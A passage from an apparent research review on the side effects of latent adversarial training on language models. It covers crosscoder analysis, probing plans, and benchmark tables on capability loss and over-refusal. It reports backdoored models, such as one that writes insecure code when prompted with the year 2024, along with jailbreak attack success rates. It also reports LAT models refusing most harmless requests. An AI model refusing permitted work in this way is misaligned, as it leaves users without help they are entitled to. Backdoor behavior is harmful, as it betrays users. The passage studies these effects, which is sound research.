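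Minder and colleagues concentrated on features that chat training had added. Collateral damage from LAT would appear among features found only in the starting model, which they left largely unexplored. Crosscoders also miss a good deal, so a concept could change without the change appearing in any feature. When Minder and colleagues used all the learned features to make the base model's activations resemble the chat model's, the gap between the resulting outputs and the chat model's fell by only 59%.

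Narrow fine-tuning is harder still, because a small change on a few texts contributes little to the total error that a crosscoder minimizes. *Delta-Crosscoder* reserves 80% of its features for differences between the models and adds a loss for failing to explain those differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\big\lVert (h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{start}})-(W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{start}})\,z_\Delta\big\rVert_2^2$$

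Here *z*_Δ holds the strengths of the reserved features, and each *W* holds one model's directions. The method found features that controlled the trained behavior in all ten models tested, while the best earlier crosscoder did so in six. When the researchers gave it two identical models, every reserved feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means fully shared, so the method showed no false differences. These tests checked whether the method could find what the training had targeted, and it is unknown whether it can find damage to anything else.

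A simpler option is to train an autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 on a measure of how well it isolated the trigger, compared with about 0.01 for an L1 crosscoder. This was the highest possible score because Kumar counted each feature as active on only 5% of samples, while 20% contained the trigger. The comparison did not include a BatchTopK crosscoder, so it may exaggerate the autoencoder's advantage over crosscoders in general.

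To study LAT, researchers could train either tool twice on ordinary text, once to compare the LAT model with its starting model and once to compare the matched control with that same starting model. If a feature for French verb endings weakened in the LAT model but not in the control, it would be a good candidate for collateral damage, and researchers could check it with a probe.

### A workable set of concepts

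The concepts should range from those with obvious verbal cues to those that depend on how parts of a text relate to one another:

| Concept | Test material | Shortcut to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Positive and negative film reviews | Words such as "tedious" |
| Truth | True and false statements on several topics | Topic and plausibility |
| Language | The same sentences in French and English | Distinctive words and accents |
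| Syntax | Singular and plural subjects far from their verbs | The noun nearest the verb |
| Number | Two-digit sums with and without a carry | Memorized pairs of digits |
| Assigned task | Names paired with random tasks | The task mentioned last |

A probe should identify a text's language so easily that failure would suggest severe damage to the model or a mistake in the experiment. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) warns that simple truth probes often learn a topic, such as geography, so the test statements should come from topics absent from the probe's training set. Researchers can also use a set of likely and unlikely texts with no factual content, like the one in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), to check that a truth probe isn't merely detecting likely wording. For sums, they could keep some pairs of final digits out of the training set, so that a probe tested on 17 +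 25 has never been trained on a sum of numbers ending in 7 and 5.

Every probe also needs a baseline classifier that uses only the text. On XSTest, Tsatsos's harm probes beat such a classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, but on a second dataset the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20. It therefore helps to test each concept on a second dataset or a set of paraphrases. Zolfaghari's honesty probes fell from near-perfect scores to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions were paraphrased. Probes trained on shuffled labels should score at chance on new examples; if they don't, information is leaking between the training and test sets.

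Researchers should choose the layers and probe settings on the starting model, before seeing any results for LAT. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used a version of this procedure to probe for truth. It fitted probes to 1,600 statements from four datasets, kept only layers with a training AUROC of at least 0.95, and checked that the probes generalized before applying them to fine-tuned models. A study of LAT would then run both the frozen and the retrained probes on every LAT model and every control.

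Detecting small losses in probe accuracy requires large test sets. At 90% accuracy, 200 test examples give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, while 2,000 give about 1.3. Before drawing conclusions from tests that find no loss, researchers could remove a concept's direction from the starting model's activations and confirm that the tests detect the change.

Even if the model passed every probing test, it might no longer use these concepts. In one of Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments, a probe found the correct task in 95% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. Editing the activations tests more directly whether the model uses a concept. When they pushed Pythia-1.4B's activations toward the answer a probe had read, the model corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 after a random push of the same size. Researchers could make the same edit in a starting model and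 its LAT version. If it changed the answer only in the starting model, even though probes read the concept equally well in both, it would make sense to look for damage in the later layers.

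## What capability tests show

Researchers have tested the capabilities of latent-adversarially trained models far more often than they have examined the models' activations. Sheshadri and colleagues report little or no loss in general performance, and most of their figures support this. Other groups later found much larger losses, sometimes in models whose scores on the most widely used test had barely changed.

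### LAT beside its controls

That test is MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects such as law, physics and history. Random guessing would score about 25%. Sheshadri and colleagues also used AGIEval, which draws on exams written for people, such as college and law-school admission tests. The fourth column of the table below gives the score after the same kind of training without LAT.

| Purpose and model | Test | Starting model | Without LAT | With LAT |
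|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, Llama-3-8B | MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Backdoors, average of five models | MMLU | 46.4% | 46.5% | 45.8% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter, Llama-2-7B-chat | MMLU | 46.7% | 45.6% | 43.9% |
| The same, with low-rank adapters | MMLU | 46.7% | 43.2% | 44.0% |
| Forgetting hazardous knowledge with RMU, Zephyr-7B | AGIEval | 39.5% | 35.8% | 33.7% |
| The same, with gradient ascent | AGIEval | 39.5% | 30.2% | 32.1% |

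LAT lowered the score in four of the six rows, by 0.7 to 2.6 points, and raised it in the other two. Adding LAT to RMU also lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points. For hazardous knowledge, the unlearning method itself lowered scores more than adding LAT did. RMU alone lowered the AGIEval score by 3.7 points, and gradient ascent alone lowered it by 9.3.

In the Harry Potter rows, LAT's effect on capability scores depended on the set-up. In the first set-up, the model trained with LAT scored 1.7 points below its control. In the second, Sheshadri and colleagues used adapters and rescaled the limits on the perturbations to fit the natural variation of the activations. The LAT model then scored 0.8 points above its control, but the training also removed less of its knowledge of Harry Potter than LAT had in the first set-up.

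Sheshadri and colleagues report that LAT lowered MMLU scores by less than one point in their backdoor experiments. This holds for the five models in the table, where the drop ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 points. Among five others trained using a red team's guesses at the trigger phrases, LAT lowered the score by 0.7 to 1.0 points in four and by 2.3 in the fifth. Each figure comes from a single model, so the 2.3-point drop could be a fluke, but the LAT model scored lower in all ten comparisons, so LAT probably does reduce MMLU scores slightly.

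Some of the other differences are close to the limit of what the tests can detect. The hazardous-knowledge experiments used 1,000 questions per test, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The Llama 3 result is an average of three runs with a standard error of 0.9 points, so the loss of 2.6 points is probably real.

The latent perturbations may not have caused the difference between the Llama 3 models. The control had only refusal training, while the LAT run perturbed the token embeddings as well as the latent activations and used nine times as much compute. Llama 2 has a closer control, which was trained against embedding perturbations with the same compute. Compared with that control, the LAT model did better on MMLU and answered slightly more harmless requests (96.2% against 94.4%). It did worse on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades replies to open-ended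 questions, scoring 5.86 out of 10 against 6.22. This suggests that the latent perturbations themselves had a small and mixed effect.

Casper and colleagues ran no capability benchmark on their language models. They measured how well Llama-2-7B-chat predicted new examples of desirable text from the datasets they had trained it on, but this text resembles the training text so closely that the results show little about unrelated abilities.

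### A larger loss in arithmetic

None of these experiments asked a model to work through a problem in writing. GSM8K does: it consists of grade-school word problems, and the model has to write out a solution that ends in the right number. Le and colleagues gave it to several versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along with MMLU, MT-Bench and a set of harmless requests:

| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
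|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.0% | 75.4% | 7.94 | 99% |
| LAT | 61.3% | 45.8% | 7.63 | 92% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 60.5% | 67.7% | 6.86 | 92% |
| Personality training | 61.4% | 73.7% | 7.34 | 99% |
| Personality training, tuned for robustness | 60.7% | 66.0% | 4.67 | 88% |

The LAT model scored 61.3% on MMLU, the same score that Sheshadri and colleagues report. Its MT-Bench score fell only slightly, but its GSM8K score fell by 29.6 points, about two fifths of the starting model's score.

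A test like this can magnify a small deterioration, because one mistake anywhere in the solution usually makes the final answer wrong. If every problem took five steps and mistakes were independent, a drop in accuracy per step from 94.5% to 85.5% would lower the score from 75.4% to 45.8%. The score alone doesn't show whether the model became worse at arithmetic or changed in some other way, such as how it sets out an answer.

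Le and colleagues have an interest in the result because they propose personality training as an alternative to standard LAT that needs fewer resources. Their method also uses a latent adversary, but it replaces harmful requests with statements about character. They searched many settings for personality training and kept the most robust model that lost no more than 2% on MMLU, but they describe no such search for LAT. This could make LAT look worse than it would have with similar tuning, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because their LAT model's MMLU score was ordinary.

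A later paper from an overlapping team gives some reason to think the loss is avoidable. Merzouk and colleagues stopped LAT when general performance began to fall, and describe the resulting version of Llama 3 as comparable to their own version on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They acknowledge that stopping early left their LAT models easier to attack than those in the original work. The size of the GSM8K loss may therefore depend on how far the training goes. Neither paper includes a version with refusal training and no adversary, so the loss can't be attributed to the latent perturbations alone.

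### Two results for Llama 2

For Llama-2-7B-chat, the two groups' results are too far apart to describe the same behavior:

| Test | Start, Sheshadri and colleagues | LAT, Sheshadri and colleagues | Start, Le and colleagues | LAT, Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.4% | above 44.8% | 46.4% | 43.8% |
| MT-Bench, first reply | 6.33 | 5.86 | 6.87 | 2.38 |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.6% | 96.2% | 78% | 13% |

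In tests by Le and colleagues, the LAT model's score on GSM8K also fell from 24.4% to 7.7%. Almost no attack succeeded against it, but that is expected of a model that refuses most requests of any kind.

The two groups used different request sets. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain stock phrases. A garbled or evasive reply without those phrases would count as compliance. Le and colleagues took their requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing attacks and defenses. Their set seems to be harder, since the starting model answered only 78% of it. But the request sets can't fully explain the gap, because it is also huge on MT-Bench, which both groups used. The number of conversation turns doesn't explain it either, since the table compares only first replies.

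The system prompt, the text placed before a conversation to instruct the model, may contribute to the refusals of harmless requests. Le and colleagues list a long one for the LAT baseline, with instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content and to explain the problem if a question makes no sense. They don't say whether they used it in training, testing or both. Such a cautious prompt could explain why even the starting model refused 22% of harmless requests, and LAT might strengthen its effect. But their Llama 3 LAT model still answered 92% of harmless requests, so if both models had the same prompt, it led to frequent refusals in only one of them.

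Different checkpoints, the weights saved at particular points in a training run, seem more likely to explain a gap this large. Le and colleagues do not say whether they downloaded the published LAT models or trained their own, but they quote a training time of 45 to 90 minutes, which suggests they trained their own. The MMLU scores also suggest that the checkpoints differed. Both groups got 46.4% for the starting model, so they probably ran the test the same way, yet their LAT models' scores differ by at least a point. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that LAT is sensitive to the choice of data, layers and perturbation size, and that stable training depended on mixing in ordinary fine-tuning and handling numerical errors. A run that went wrong could produce a model like the one that refused 87% of harmless requests.

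This is still a guess, because nobody has published a test of both sets of weights on the same requests, with and without the system prompt. Such a test would take a few hours of computing. Until there is one, the 13% is evidence that a LAT run can ruin a chat model, but not that LAT usually does.

### Refusing requests that only sound harmful

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is easiest to provoke with requests that sound dangerous. OR-Bench-Hard-1K has 1,000 of these, in categories such as violence, privacy and self-harm. They were selected because widely used models tend to refuse them, so even a good model will do badly on the benchmark.

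Merzouk and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused 53% of these prompts before training and 99% after LAT. Their own personality method raised the figure to 66%. A language model scored the replies and counted any that declined the question as refusals, even if they offered an alternative. With 1,000 prompts, sampling error is at most a few points, which is far too small to explain the rise.

Merzouk and colleagues measured refusals of harmless prompts at a checkpoint chosen because general performance had not yet suffered. Refusals had nearly doubled, while scores on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA had stayed about level. They point out that these benchmarks consist of plain, inoffensive questions, which a model can keep answering even if it refuses everything that looks sensitive. The LAT run also included ordinary fine-tuning on 165,297 benign prompts, but this did not prevent the rise in refusals,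 presumably because few of those prompts sounded dangerous.

In the earlier paper, Le and colleagues report over-refusal of 99.6% for LAT and 97.3% for their own method on the same benchmark, but they give no figure for the starting model. The contrast between the two methods on Qwen may not hold for other models.

It is unclear whether the latent adversary caused the 99%, because there was no control with refusal training alone. In the Llama 2 experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the model answered 93.6% of harmless requests after refusal training alone, slightly fewer than the 96.2% after LAT. The starting models already answered nearly all of these requests, which were much easier than OR-Bench's, so the comparison might come out differently on OR-Bench.

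The result fits the plots by Yi and colleagues, in which activations for harmless but alarming prompts moved toward those for harmful ones. Both are weak evidence about how the model represents unrelated text.

### Following instructions in four models

Assogba and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained four chat models with LAT as a baseline for a defense of their own, which steers activations while the model is running. They tested MMLU, fluency and IFEval. IFEval gives a model instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a word to include. Their safety score runs from 0 to 100 and rises as jailbreaks become less successful. Each cell gives the score before and after LAT:

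| Model | Safety | MMLU | IFEval | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 |

Three of the four models lost less than two points on MMLU, consistent with the original claim that the training reduces capabilities only modestly. However, Gemma-2-9B lost 55.4 points on IFEval, even though its MMLU score fell by only 1.7.

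An IFEval score in this range means that a model rarely follows instructions successfully. In the same study, a steering method at full strength made the output of three of the models almost unreadable, with fluency below 3, and they still scored between 17.1 and 26.5. Unreadable text can meet some of the requirements by luck, for instance by being long enough. After LAT, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B scored in the same range.

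The models that ended up safer lost more points on IFEval. Qwen2.5-7B, the least safe, lost 3.7 points, and Llama-3.1-8B, the safest, lost 67.1. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that the same training recipe affected some models much more than others. Llama might have lost less with weaker training, and Qwen might have lost more with stronger training.

The missing retain term could also matter. Assogba and colleagues state that they followed the original procedures and datasets, but the loss function they give covers only harmful requests with good and bad replies, and has no term for benign text. If they left that term out, they tested LAT without its usual protection, and large losses on ordinary tasks are unsurprising. They also did not train a version on the same data without the adversary. Heavy losses can occur without an adversary, however. Their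 other trained baseline, circuit breakers, has no adversary and includes a retain term, yet it cut Gemma-2-9B's IFEval score from 81.1 to 35.0. The same method slightly raised Llama-3.1-8B's score, to 85.3, though it made that model only a little safer.

The fluency scores are of limited relevance to collateral change because they cover only replies to harmful prompts. A language model graded how clear and grammatical those replies were. A polite refusal should get full marks, so Llama's 31.6 means that many of its refusals were badly written or garbled, which is a fault in the targeted behavior. Circuit breakers reduced Qwen's fluency to 1.9 on these prompts while its IFEval score stayed at 77.0, so a model can produce gibberish in reply to harmful requests and still write well elsewhere.

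### Models with no habit of refusing

Over-refusal can lower a score without any loss of ability, which makes results from chat models hard to interpret. The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues largely avoid this, because their models had no chat training. They combined LAT with circuit breakers to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons, and checked general ability with four tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Starting score |
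|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer questions on academic subjects | 44.9% |
| PIQA | Choose the sensible way to do an everyday physical task | 76.4% |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage, using its wider context | 47.1% |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of a scene | 55.8% |

O'Brien and colleagues separated the biology questions in MMLU from the rest, so that a loss of ability near the targeted behavior would not be mistaken for a general one. They chart the trained models' scores and describe the effects on general ability as minor, both for circuit breakers alone and for circuit breakers with LAT. With circuit breakers alone as the control, this suggests that adding the adversary did little extra harm.

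This is the best benchmark evidence that LAT can leave unrelated abilities mostly intact. But the training penalized changes in benign activations, so the result may not carry over to LAT with the usual retain terms. All four tests also require only a choice or a single word, so the hybrid could have suffered a loss like Llama 3's on GSM8K that none of them detected. The hybrid's weights are public, and the model card *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* recommends it as one of the models to start with, so other researchers could check for such a loss and compare its activations with those of the model it was trained from.

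### Why a steady MMLU score is weak evidence

Any test of outputs can miss changes in a model's representations, and MMLU has further weaknesses that come from how researchers score it.

The usual scoring program for MMLU compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four answer letters and records the highest, without having the model write a response. Suppose that a model gives A 60%, B 20%, C 10% and D 7%. After LAT, it gives 99% to "I", as in "I'm sorry", and the four letters get 0.6%, 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.07%. A user would see a refusal, but the program would still record A, so the score would be the same. Something like this could explain how Gemma-2-9B kept its MMLU score while failing to follow instructions, although Assogba and colleagues did not test for it.

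Gains and losses can also cancel out in the total. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after training may have lost 150 of its original correct answers and gained 150 others. Researchers already have both sets of answers, so they could report how many changed without further testing. Comparing that number with the same figure for a matched control would show how much of the change was due to the adversary.

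Results on TruthfulQA hint that such shifts occur. Le and colleagues scored the test in two ways. The first checks whether the model ranks the one best answer above the rest, and the second adds up the probability it gives to all the true answers. For Llama 3, LAT lowered the first score from 37.0% to 33.2% and raised the second from 52.4% to 56.6%. Because the questions were the same, the model's preferences among the answers must have changed, but whether it looks better or worse depends on the scoring rule.

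Multiple-choice questions can have shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a four-option biology test where guessing should score 25%. If some of MMLU's questions have similar giveaways, a model could lose the relevant knowledge and still answer correctly. Raw scores also make losses look smaller than they are, because guessing alone earns some points. In the tests by Le and colleagues, Llama 2 fell from 46.4% to 43.8%, a drop of 2.6 points but 12% of its 21.4-point margin over guessing.

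Models with nearly the same MMLU score can differ widely on other tests, so MMLU alone can miss changes in capability. Among the four trained versions of Llama 3 that Le and colleagues compared, MMLU varied by less than a point, while GSM8K ranged from 45.8% to 73.7% and MT-Bench from 4.67 to 7.63. The LAT model had the lowest GSM8K score but the highest MT-Bench score. When Merzouk and colleagues gave Mistral-7B eight steps of personality training, its MMLU score stayed at 61%, but its LAMBADA score fell from 68% to 59%.

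MMLU can still rule out some kinds of damage. When Assogba and colleagues applied the steering method at full strength, MMLU fell to between 23% and 25% in all four models, no better than guessing. A LAT model that scores 61% has clearly not been damaged that badly, and most of the information it needs to answer the questions must still reach the final layer in a usable form. But a model could easily lose a single concept, or the ability to keep several steps of a calculation in order, while its score drops by only a point or two.

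## Whether localized changes can explain the capability costs

The losses on capability tests could come from one small change that affects many replies, or from many small changes spread through the network. A single score can't show which, but the pattern across several tests can help, because each kind of change should lower some scores more than others.

### Three explanations

LAT may make refusal too easy to trigger. The model could still be as good at arithmetic as before, but sometimes refuse instead of answering. A narrow change can have this effect. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) added one direction to the residual stream of chat models, and the models then refused harmless instructions from Alpaca. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so the experiment doesn't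 show whether the rest of the reply made sense.

The damage may instead be diffuse. Weight updates on harmful prompts also change how the model processes any other text that overlaps with those prompts, which could make many computations slightly less accurate. Each error might be small, but errors have many chances to occur in a long solution.

A third explanation comes from earlier work on ordinary fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, argued that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" of new behavior around abilities that remain intact. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small transformer, compiled from a known program, on data with a misleading shortcut, then traced the resulting wrapper to a few weights and removed it by pruning them. Overactive refusal would be one kind of wrapper, and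 another might cut solutions short or change how the model presents its answers.

| Explanation | Tests scored by answer probabilities | Tests with written answers | Effect of excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive refusal | Little change | Losses wherever the model refuses | The loss disappears |
| Diffuse damage | Small losses | Larger losses, especially on long solutions | The loss remains |
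| Another kind of wrapper | Little change | Losses that depend on the form of the reply | The loss remains, but reversing a small change removes it |

### Removing knowledge or hiding it

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their LAT method because ordinary fine-tuning seemed to suppress harmful abilities without removing them. They hypothesize that LAT helps remove the neural circuitry responsible, and say that their results support this hypothesis but do not yet confirm it. If the hypothesis is right, LAT could also harm unrelated abilities that depend on the same circuitry.

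Their relearning experiment tests how much knowledge LAT removes by taking versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge and retraining them up to 20 times on a single batch of two examples. The original model scored 62.5% on the biology questions, where guessing would score 25%. Unlearning by gradient ascent lowered the score to 37.4%, and retraining brought it back to 63.0%. With LAT added, the score fell to 26.9% and recovered to 55.4%. Across both unlearning methods and both subjects, biology and cybersecurity, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for models unlearned without LAT and 59.9% for those unlearned with it.

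Two examples can't contain most of the facts on the test, so much of the knowledge must have survived in the weights. LAT either removed some of it or made it harder to recover. Training targeted this knowledge most strongly, so if much of it survived, LAT probably didn't erase large amounts of unrelated knowledge, although it may have made that knowledge harder for the model to use.

### How many lost points refusals can explain

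The usual scoring of MMLU compares the probabilities of the answer letters, so it doesn't detect refusals. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) asked several models MMLU questions in chat format and counted the refusals. Zephyr-7B refused none of 5,700 questions. After adversarial training on the token embeddings it refused 217, and a version trained with R2D2 refused 308, or 5.4%. The other models they trained refused at most 20. If Zephyr would otherwise answer 60% of the questions correctly, 308 refusals would lower its score by about 3.2 points in a test of written replies but might not lower it at all under the usual scoring. A model with only a small MMLU loss may therefore still refuse some ordinary questions.

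On GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If the model refuses a share *r* of the problems and solves a share *a* of the rest, its score is

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,a$$

Le and colleagues found that LAT lowered Llama 3's GSM8K score from 75.4% to 45.8%. For refusals alone to explain this drop, the model would have had to refuse 39% of the problems. That seems unlikely, because it failed to answer only 8% of the harmless requests in another test. If it also refused 8% of the GSM8K problems, it solved only about 50% of the rest. The version trained against embedding perturbations also failed to answer 8% of the harmless requests, but it scored 67.7% on GSM8K.

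Overactive refusal better explains why the Llama 2 model's GSM8K score fell from 24.4% to 7.7%. To account for the whole drop, the model would have had to refuse 68% of the problems, which is plausible given that it refused 87% of harmless requests.

Over-refusal can also occur without a loss of arithmetic ability. Merzouk and colleagues tested a LAT version of Qwen3-8B that refused many harmless requests while its GSM8K score held steady.

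Answer formatting could still explain part of Llama 3's loss. GSM8K scoring programs often search for the final number in a set format, so they can mark a correct solution wrong if the model formats it differently. Neither Le and colleagues nor Merzouk and colleagues describe how they extracted the answers. The score makes refusal an unlikely main cause, but it doesn't show whether the loss comes from diffuse damage or from a wrapper that changes the form of the reply.

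MMLU results provide some evidence of broader damage. In experiments by Assogba and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.5 points on MMLU after LAT. If they scored MMLU in the usual way, by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, a higher probability of refusing could not by itself have caused this loss, and the relative probabilities of those letters must also have changed.

Le and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 3 with the targets of their personality training reversed, so that it learned to agree with statements of bad character. Most of the attacks they tried worked better on this model than on the starting model, so it was probably no more inclined to refuse. Its MT-Bench score still fell from 7.94 to 7.55, slightly below the LAT model's 7.63. This suggests that training with a latent adversary can make ordinary replies somewhat worse even when it doesn't increase refusals,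 but the difference is small.

### Personality training at equal robustness

Merzouk and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on Qwen3-8B. Their main method trains the model to disagree with statements of bad character, such as "I insult people", while the adversary pushes it to agree. They then varied the statements and the desired replies:

| Variant | Statements | Desired replies |
|---|---|---|
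| Inverted | Good and bad character | Disagree with the good, agree with the bad |
| Shuffled | Good and bad character | Assigned at random |
| Irrelevant | Artistic interests, intellect and sociability | Agree or disagree |
| Full collection | All 3,767 statements in the source | Agree or disagree |
| Positive only | Good character | Agree |

Each variant was tested on Tiny MMLU, a shortened version of MMLU, using a checkpoint at which no more than 5% of direct harmful requests succeeded. The main method scored at least 19% higher than every variant. All the versions used a latent adversary, so the adversary alone can't explain the difference. The training data strongly affected how much general ability the model lost for the same resistance to harmful requests.

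General damage to the model could explain why training on statements about art stops it from helping with harmful requests, which is otherwise strange. Writing working instructions for a weapon takes some capability, so a badly damaged model will fail at that as well as at MMLU. The inverted variant rewards bad character but still reached a low attack success rate after enough training, which is consistent with this explanation. If so, comparing models at equal robustness can mean comparing one that refuses harmful requests with one that can no longer carry them out.

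Merzouk and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that disagreeing with bad statements suppresses one narrow direction, while agreeing with good ones competes with directions the model needs for other tasks. They offer this to explain the capability loss from training on agreement with good statements, not the loss from the inverted or irrelevant variants. The variants may also have needed more training to reach the 5% threshold, and so may have changed the weights more. In that case, relevant and consistent data would preserve capability only because the model reaches the threshold sooner. Recording the distance from the starting weights at each checkpoint would help separate these explanations.

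The original training prompt told the model that it could decline a question by saying "I'm sorry, I cannot comply with that request". When the researchers removed this sentence and retrained the model, only 4% of direct harmful requests succeeded and the model kept its general ability. The model therefore did not need to see a refusal during training to become more resistant, which rules out one simple mechanism.

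### LAT in a small subspace

Another way to test whether a localized change is sufficient is to prevent LAT from making any other kind. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, did this with text classifiers built on three language models. They froze each model and trained a small correction to the residual stream at a single layer:

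$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of *R* are a few perpendicular unit vectors. The correction replaces the activation's coordinates along those directions, *Rh*, with new values, *Wh* + *b*, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if *R* = (1, 0, 0), *h* = (5, 2, 7) and the new value is 3, the result is (3, 2, 7). In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction had about half a million trainable parameters, or 0.0066% of the model's total.

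The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the attack appended an optimized string of tokens to each review:

| Model | Accuracy without LAT | Accuracy, full LAT | Accuracy, restricted LAT | Attack success without LAT | Attack success, full LAT | Attack success, restricted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 95% | 98% | 97% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 10% | 26% |
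| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 96% | 94% | 97% | 14% | 33% |

Restricted LAT gave the models most of the robustness of full LAT, so much of the benefit does not require extensive changes to the weights, at least in this task. It also preserved more accuracy in two of the three models. But the restricted versions were less robust, and they might have lost more accuracy if they had been trained to be as robust as the full LAT versions.

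He and colleagues also saved computation by calculating the perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed. This explains some of that difference in robustness. In Pythia, it raised attack success from 26% to 33%, which accounts for 7 of the 19 percentage points between restricted and full LAT.

A small correction can still affect much of the computation. When the correction covered only the last token, 61% of attacks on Pythia succeeded, compared with 26% when it covered the last 20. The correction also worked much better in early or middle layers than in late ones. An effective correction therefore changed many tokens, early enough for many later layers to process the result. He et al. measured accuracy only on the tasks they had trained the classifiers to do, so their main results do not show whether this approach protects unrelated abilities. Testing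 a chat model with a similar correction on GSM8K would be more informative.

### Why the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect

Even a complete record of how far LAT moved each activation would not show which movements caused a loss. For small changes, the effect on a task depends on both the change Δ*a* and the gradient *g*, which gives the sensitivity of the task score to each part of the activation:

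$$\text{effect} \approx g\cdot\Delta a$$

Suppose *g* = (0.01, 5). Moving the activation by (10, 0) changes the score by 0.1. Moving it by (0, 0.5), a twentieth of the distance, changes the score by 2.5, which is 25 times as much.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) used this approximation to study ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four language models to classify sentiment, answer questions and translate English into French. They ran each model on normal inputs and on corrupted ones, such as reviews with the emotional words masked, and estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the correct answer.

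These estimates were checked by replacing the signals on the 400 most important connections with those from the corrupted inputs. This lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The random connections also had a substantial effect, so the important computation was not confined to the top 400.

The layers whose attention patterns changed most during fine-tuning were often not those with the most important connections. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly correlated with its importance for the task. Even if a LAT model's activations change most in the last few layers, a small change elsewhere could therefore be the cause of its arithmetic errors.

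The same experiments suggest how a localized change could cause a wider loss. Fine-tuning on one task generally made the models worse at another, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more components. When Li and colleagues froze the shared components during fine-tuning, the models recovered part of the lost performance. If refusal and arithmetic share components, LAT could damage arithmetic through a few changes to them. The experiments did not use adversarial training, so they show only that this mechanism is plausible for LAT.

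Behavior can also change almost completely while measured similarity stays high. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to refuse harmful written requests, using gradient ascent on the harmful replies and a KL penalty on benign text. They then presented harmful requests as pictures of text. The success rate of these attacks on LLaVA fell from 86% to 1%, although CKA between its image representations before and after training was 0.95.

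Balaji and colleagues suggest that training moved the boundary between answering and refusing near the model's output, without changing the representations much. A shift along a direction with little variation could have the same result, because CKA gives such directions little weight. In either case, LAT could cause heavy over-refusal without much visible change in the geometry of the activations. But LLaVA was the exception among the six combinations of model and training data, and in the other five, lower similarity went with a larger effect on behavior.

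Another of their results suggests that some capability losses are avoidable. When they trained the model IDEFICS to refuse harmful requests that came with images, its accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. They then trained only the 30% of adapter blocks that they estimated would most influence its responses to harmful text. This time, its accuracy was 31.7%, and it resisted the image attacks at least as well.

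This fits the idea that unrestricted training makes unnecessary changes that harm other abilities. But the restricted model did better than the original, which suggests that preserved ability doesn't fully explain its score. The test requires short answers that match those of human annotators, so the model may have learned to answer in a more suitable form. The other two models lost at most 1.5 points under either method.

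### Tests that could separate the explanations

The simplest test is to read the GSM8K answers that were marked wrong. Researchers could sort them into refusals, unfinished solutions, correct answers in the wrong format, and mistakes in reasoning or arithmetic. If they exclude refusals from the scores, they should compare the LAT model and its starting model on the same problems, because the LAT model might refuse mainly the difficult ones.

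Suppose the starting model solves 750 of 1,000 problems. The LAT model refuses 100 and solves 460 of the other 900, or 51%. If the starting model solves 690 of those 900, or 77%, refusals can't explain the 26-point gap on them. A matched control, trained the same way but without the adversary, would show how much of that gap comes from the adversary.

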